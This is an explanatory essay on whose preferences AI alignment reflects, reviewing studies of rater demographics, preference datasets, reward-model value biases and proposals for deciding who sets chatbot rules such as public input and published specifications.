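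Whether raters are a representative sample is a separate question from whether they have the right to decide how a chatbot behaves. A jury is too small to be a good sample of a country, but people accept its verdicts because of how courts select and instruct it. Even a perfectly representative sample of Americans would have no obvious authority over how a chatbot talks to Nigerians.

### OpenAI's account of InstructGPT

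Ouyang and colleagues discuss whom they aligned InstructGPT to. The most direct influence came from about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Nineteen of them answered a voluntary, anonymous survey.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Nationality | Filipino 22%, Bangladeshi 22%, American 17%, seven other nationalities 5% each |
| Ethnicity | Southeast Asian 53%, White 32%, Latinx 16%, Black 11%, East Asian 5% |
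| Age | Under 35: 74%; 65 or over: 0% |
| Gender | Male 50%, female 44%, non-binary or other 6% |
| Highest qualification | Undergraduate degree 53%, master's degree 37%, high school 11% |

So few contractors replied that 22% is about four people, and those who didn't reply may have been different. But nine in ten of those who did reply had a degree, a far higher share than in any country's general public. OpenAI could not legally choose contractors by demographic group, so it had no simple way to make the group more representative.

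The researchers also influenced the contractors' judgements, since they wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers had an influence too, because they supplied most of the prompts and so determined which tasks the contractors judged. These customers did not represent all users of language models, let alone everyone affected by them. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, which skewed the group towards the company's networks. Customers may also want something that their own users don't, such as a model that keeps people on a platform for as long as possible.

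Ouyang and colleagues claim only that their method can align a model to a particular group of people for a particular use. They say they are not claiming that the contractors, the researchers or the customers are the right source of preferences. They think no system can satisfy everyone's preferences at once. When a response would mainly affect a minority group, they suggest giving more weight to raters from that group. They also suggest models that different groups could adjust to their own preferences, but warn that such models could still affect people outside those groups.

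The InstructGPT results are good evidence of what contractors hired and instructed by OpenAI preferred. Anyone who cites them as evidence of what people in general prefer also has to assume that these contractors' preferences are representative.

### What changes when other people choose

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, studied how much the choice of raters matters. They used Prolific, a site for recruiting study participants, to find 1,500 people born in 75 countries. The participants talked to 21 language models, often about controversial subjects, and scored the answers.

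The ranking of the models depended on who scored them. Compared with the overall ranking, one Llama model fell seven places among participants in Asia, a Mistral model rose seven places in Africa, and Google's PaLM 2 fell four places in the United States. Some of this is probably noise, because random samples of 100 participants also produced quite different rankings. The ranking also changed with the subject of the conversation. Zephyr, a small open model, did well on controversial subjects but not in unguided conversations, while Claude 2 did the opposite.

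Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a panel choose one model for everybody. They drew a panel from the participants, found the model it scored highest on average, and looked at how the wider population had scored that model. Larger panels tended to choose better. Among Americans, a panel of 100 men chose worse for the population than a mixed panel of the same size. A panel of 100 white participants seemed to choose slightly better for the population as a whole than a representative panel, but it left non-white participants worse off, which the population average doesn't show.

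No model was the first choice of a majority. When American participants saw the most popular model beside others, usually three, they chose it at most 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. A single model might still be able to please a majority, since participants could choose only among existing models.

The participants also influenced which questions the models answered. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men, and older people asked more about elections and travel. But people from different backgrounds often asked the same thing. In one cluster of near-identical prompts about whether God exists, seven participants were religious and seven were not. Kirk and colleagues found that people still disagreed about answers when the prompts were this similar, so differences in subject matter can't explain all the disagreement.

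PRISM is broader than most preference datasets, but all its participants spoke English, and they were more often white, Western and educated than the world's population.

### Choosing from a narrow menu

Even a representative group can choose only from the responses it sees. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people who tell a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If every candidate response is secular, they will all choose a secular response, and the reward model can't learn that some wanted an answer that draws on their faith.

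To find out how narrow the range of answers is, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers to everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. Most sets of answers varied along one of two dimensions that the World Values Survey uses to compare societies. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with economic and physical security to concern with self-expression.

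In all five countries, people's choices centred on balanced answers but spread widely in every direction. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their average scores were on the secular and self-expressive side. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the models' range. The models leaned the same way, though less strongly, in French, Italian and Portuguese. In Hindi, some gave more traditional and security-minded answers.

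The 41% measures coverage, not the rate of agreement. The true spread of people's values may be smaller than the survey suggests, because each participant saw only about seven prompts on each dimension, and even someone who chose at random could easily score some way from the centre. But random choice doesn't explain why all the models leaned to the same side.

Developers usually draw candidate responses independently from one or more models. When Zhang and colleagues drew sets of four responses this way, only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer and 30% included one that emphasised security. When they instead asked a model to write four responses together "that represent diverse values", these figures rose to 60% and 53%.

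Deliberately varying the responses made a large difference to training. The researchers used an AI judge to label responses to PRISM prompts as if the rater consistently favoured one kind of value, such as traditional ones. Models fine-tuned on independently drawn responses expressed that value hardly more than before, even when the responses came from 21 different models. After fine-tuning on the deliberately varied responses, the same judge preferred the models to the original ones about 70% to 90% of the time. Because that judge also labelled the training data, the experiment measures whether a model can learn a preference from the data, not whether people like the outcome.

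The researchers used the same method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid raters in the five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and a subset of 2,215 raters is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's public comparisons from 2022 came from only 115 raters and were entirely in English.

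### How much of the difference survives training

Differences between groups of raters matter to users only if they change the trained policy. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. They estimated by regression that men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

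The researchers then used DPO to fine-tune seven models on the ratings of one group at a time, with equal numbers of ratings from the groups they compared. They also varied how they recorded and combined the ratings.

| Change to the training data | Effect on the trained policy |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | Toxicity lower by 0.035 |
| Liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness higher by 0.049 |
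| White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' | Emotional awareness higher by 0.046 |
| Five-point scale instead of yes or no | Toxicity lower by 0.044 |
| Every rating instead of the majority's | Toxicity lower by 0.084 |
| Every rating instead of unanimous ones only | Toxicity lower by 0.203 |

The differences between groups were statistically significant but small, and how disagreement was handled mattered more. The advantage of keeping every rating is probably not mainly due to the extra examples it gives the model, because averaging the ratings worked nearly as well and leaves only one label per response.

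These results don't show that one group's ratings produce a better policy, because GPT-4o-mini scored the policies' responses. If its scores for emotional awareness are closer to those of White raters, it will score the policy trained on their ratings higher, whether or not Black users would. Agreement within each group was also far from perfect, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

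Other work has found that demographic differences matter less than one might expect. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) used raters' gender, race and education to predict whether an AI rater would agree with them. The best predictor by far was how much people disagreed with each other about the text.

These findings are consistent if the choice of raters matters mostly for contested questions. Contractors in Manila and customers in Ohio will probably agree that a summary should include the main point, but they are less likely to agree on what to tell a teenager who wants to leave the family's religion. A developer could therefore use almost any careful raters for uncontested questions and spend its money on a broader group for contested ones.

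Small differences can also add up over training. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) compared models' answers to 2,556 questions from international opinion surveys before and after preference training. Before training, every model agreed more with Nigerian respondents than with American ones, and afterwards every model agreed more with the Americans. The models also moved towards American opinions relative to those of Jordan and China, but not relative to those of Brazil, Germany or Australia. The comparison does not separate the raters' influence from that of the prompts, the candidate responses or the training method.

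### Whom an AI rater represents

An AI rater doesn't belong to any population, so it can represent people only indirectly. It might stand for the people who wrote its instructions, the people whose writing and feedback it was trained on, or a person it has to imitate.

The people who write an AI rater's instructions have a strong claim to be the ones it stands for when those instructions are detailed. Anthropic's January 2026 announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, says that Claude uses the constitution to create training data, including rankings of possible responses. Those rankings are meant to apply principles written at Anthropic with advice from outside experts. But the constitution mostly explains its reasons and relies on Claude's judgement instead of giving strict rules, so it can't settle every comparison. The more it leaves open, the more the outcome depends on what the model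 learned elsewhere. Halpern and colleagues add that a constitution is also a way of pooling people's principles, and that somebody still has to decide what happens when those principles conflict.

The people who wrote a reward model's pretraining text can influence its judgements even after it has learned from human comparisons. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score each model gave to every token in its vocabulary.

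Reward models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and those built on Gemma to words about love and relationships. The difference was medium-sized, at about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). Relationship words still outnumbered achievement words in the top ten for both families, by an average of five to none for Gemma and 3.67 to 2.33 for Llama.

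Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the underlying language models before any preference training. They then trained their own reward models on identical comparisons. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed until about a third of the way through training, then stopped narrowing. With around 100,000 or more, the gap between Llama and Gemma largely disappeared, but both still differed from reward models built on Qwen. Another team's reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because its method deliberately preserved some of the original model's abilities.

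One-word answers are an artificial test, but the original model's influence probably lasts because few raters ever compare "love" with "freedom". Where the comparisons contain little information about a question, the reward model relies on what it learned from its original training text. Two developers could buy the same comparisons from the same raters and still get reward models with different values because they started from different models.

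### Imitating a group or a person

Some researchers have tried to find out which people an AI rater most resembles. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, had 23 open-weight models judge how polite, intimate or offensive a text was on a five-point scale. They compared the probabilities that a model gave to the five points with the ratings from different groups of people, using the score

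$$s = 1 - \frac{\text{EMD}}{4}$$

where EMD, the earth mover's distance, is the amount of probability that would have to move to make the two sets match, multiplied by how far it has to move. Suppose a model always chooses 3, while half of a group choose 3 and the other half choose 5. Half of the probability has to move two points, so the distance is 1 and the score is 0.75.

When not told whose view to take, the models matched White raters better than Black or Asian raters, and college-educated raters best of all. They matched men and women almost equally well. For models trained to follow instructions, the gap between White and Black raters was 0.047, which is like moving 19% of the probability by one point on the scale.

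One remedy is to tell the model whose view to take. This helped models trained only to predict text, but it often made the problem worse with the instruction-trained models that developers would normally use as raters. The table shows how far each group's average rating differed from the overall human average, and how far the instruction moved these models' ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Judgement | Group | Real difference | Change when told to answer as that group |
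|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | Black raters | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Offensiveness | Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Politeness | Asian raters | −0.027 | +0.029 |

The models seem to have applied stereotypes about who takes offence. When they rated offensiveness, telling them to answer as a Black rater made their ratings match those of Black raters less well than giving no instruction. A developer who used this method to make up for a lack of Black raters would therefore have appeared to fix the problem while making the ratings less representative of Black raters' views.

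In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) turned the scores of seven open reward models into probabilities and compared them with answers to American opinion polls. The probabilities most closely matched the answers of people from the South and people with less formal education. Overall agreement depended mainly on the reward model, but the ranking of the groups was fairly consistent, with an average rank correlation of 0.67.

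Part of the disagreement over education may come from the measure. Occhipinti and colleagues warn that a model that spreads its probability evenly will look closer to a group whose members disagree a lot, even if it doesn't capture their views any better. They checked their results in ways that avoid this problem. The same problem could help explain why Elle found that people with more extreme political views matched the reward models poorly. The two studies also used different models and questions, so it would be premature to say that AI raters in general represent any one social group.

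Imitating one person works somewhat better than imitating a group, if the person has already made some judgements. For *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 4,200 judgements from 32 trained raters, who could choose either response or neither. The raters later watched replays of their work and explained their choices aloud. An AI rater that saw up to eight examples from one person predicted that person's other choices up to 9.9 percentage points more accurately than an AI rater without examples. The spoken explanations helped most, while records of what people had clicked and read often made the predictions worse.

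The 9.9-point gain was the best result among many combinations of models and examples, so the usual gain was smaller. Raters who disagreed with the consensus were also harder to imitate. This is a serious limitation, because theirs are the views a generic AI rater is most likely to miss. Simulation could extend the judgements of a group that a developer has already consulted, but it can't replace consulting them.

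### Who should decide

Better sampling would show whether the raters resemble the people affected, but not whose preferences should count. In a 2020 paper on values and alignment, Gabriel argues that people will go on disagreeing about morality, so the main task is to find fair principles for AI that they can accept despite their differences. Developers and their critics have suggested several groups that could choose or apply such principles.

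**Users** know what they asked for and live with many of the consequences, so it seems reasonable to let them decide how a product treats them. But a product also affects people who never use it. If a manager asks a chatbot to summarise job applications, the applicants have more at stake than the manager but never get to rate the summary. Users may also want things that harm themselves or others, and the minority who leave feedback are not typical users.

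**Representative samples** include people who would never volunteer or click a button. The PRISM experiment supports using them, since large representative panels mostly chose better than small or restricted ones. The developer still has to decide which population to represent, and a global product has no obvious one. A group that makes up 2% of the population will also have only about six members in a representative sample of 300, and the majority can outvote them, as in the Pell Grant example. Giving affected groups more weight, as Ouyang and colleagues propose, would help, but the developer would have to choose the weights.

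**Experts** can spot errors that ordinary raters miss, which is a good reason to let doctors judge medical facts. They have much less authority on questions of value. A doctor may know the risks of a treatment better than a patient does but still have no special right to say which risks are worth taking. Experts also disagree with each other, as the researchers who judged AI safety proposals for *TASTE* did. Kirk and colleagues raise the possibility that people's position in society affects their authority to define harm, so the relevant expert on an insult may be someone who has been its target.

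**Public input** lets people debate general rules instead of rating thousands of individual responses. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. The resulting constitution shared about half of its ideas with Anthropic's. A model trained on the public constitution performed about as well on language and maths tests as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes. This is good evidence that public input is practical and need not make a model less capable.

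The main objection is that Anthropic still controls the process. It chose the participants, removed some proposals and turned the rest into principles that a model could use. It also favoured proposals with broad support, which makes sense for a shared set of rules but leaves out the disputes where who decides matters most.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) raises a similar problem. The company asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge responses to contested prompts, and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the Spec. Where they didn't, OpenAI made some changes but declined or postponed others, and the participants had no power to make the company follow their advice.

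**A published company specification** at least makes it clear who is responsible. Outsiders can criticise the rules and compare them with the model's behaviour to show when the company breaks them. They can't do this with a reward model if the comparisons and guidelines used to train it are secret. But publishing a rule doesn't give anyone else a say in it, and a company may write rules that suit its business. A general rule such as "be respectful" also leaves the difficult decisions to the people or AI raters who apply it.

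These approaches can be combined. A company could publish its rules, ask representative samples about the contested ones, rely on experts for facts and let users adjust the style. It would also have to explain how it handled conflicting answers, because people can be consulted without having any influence. Kirk and colleagues note that their own participants' contribution to better chatbots depends on whether developers and regulators listen. They add that the people who supply feedback rarely share in the profits. Paying raters fairly would address part of that complaint, but it would not by itself give them a say in the rules.
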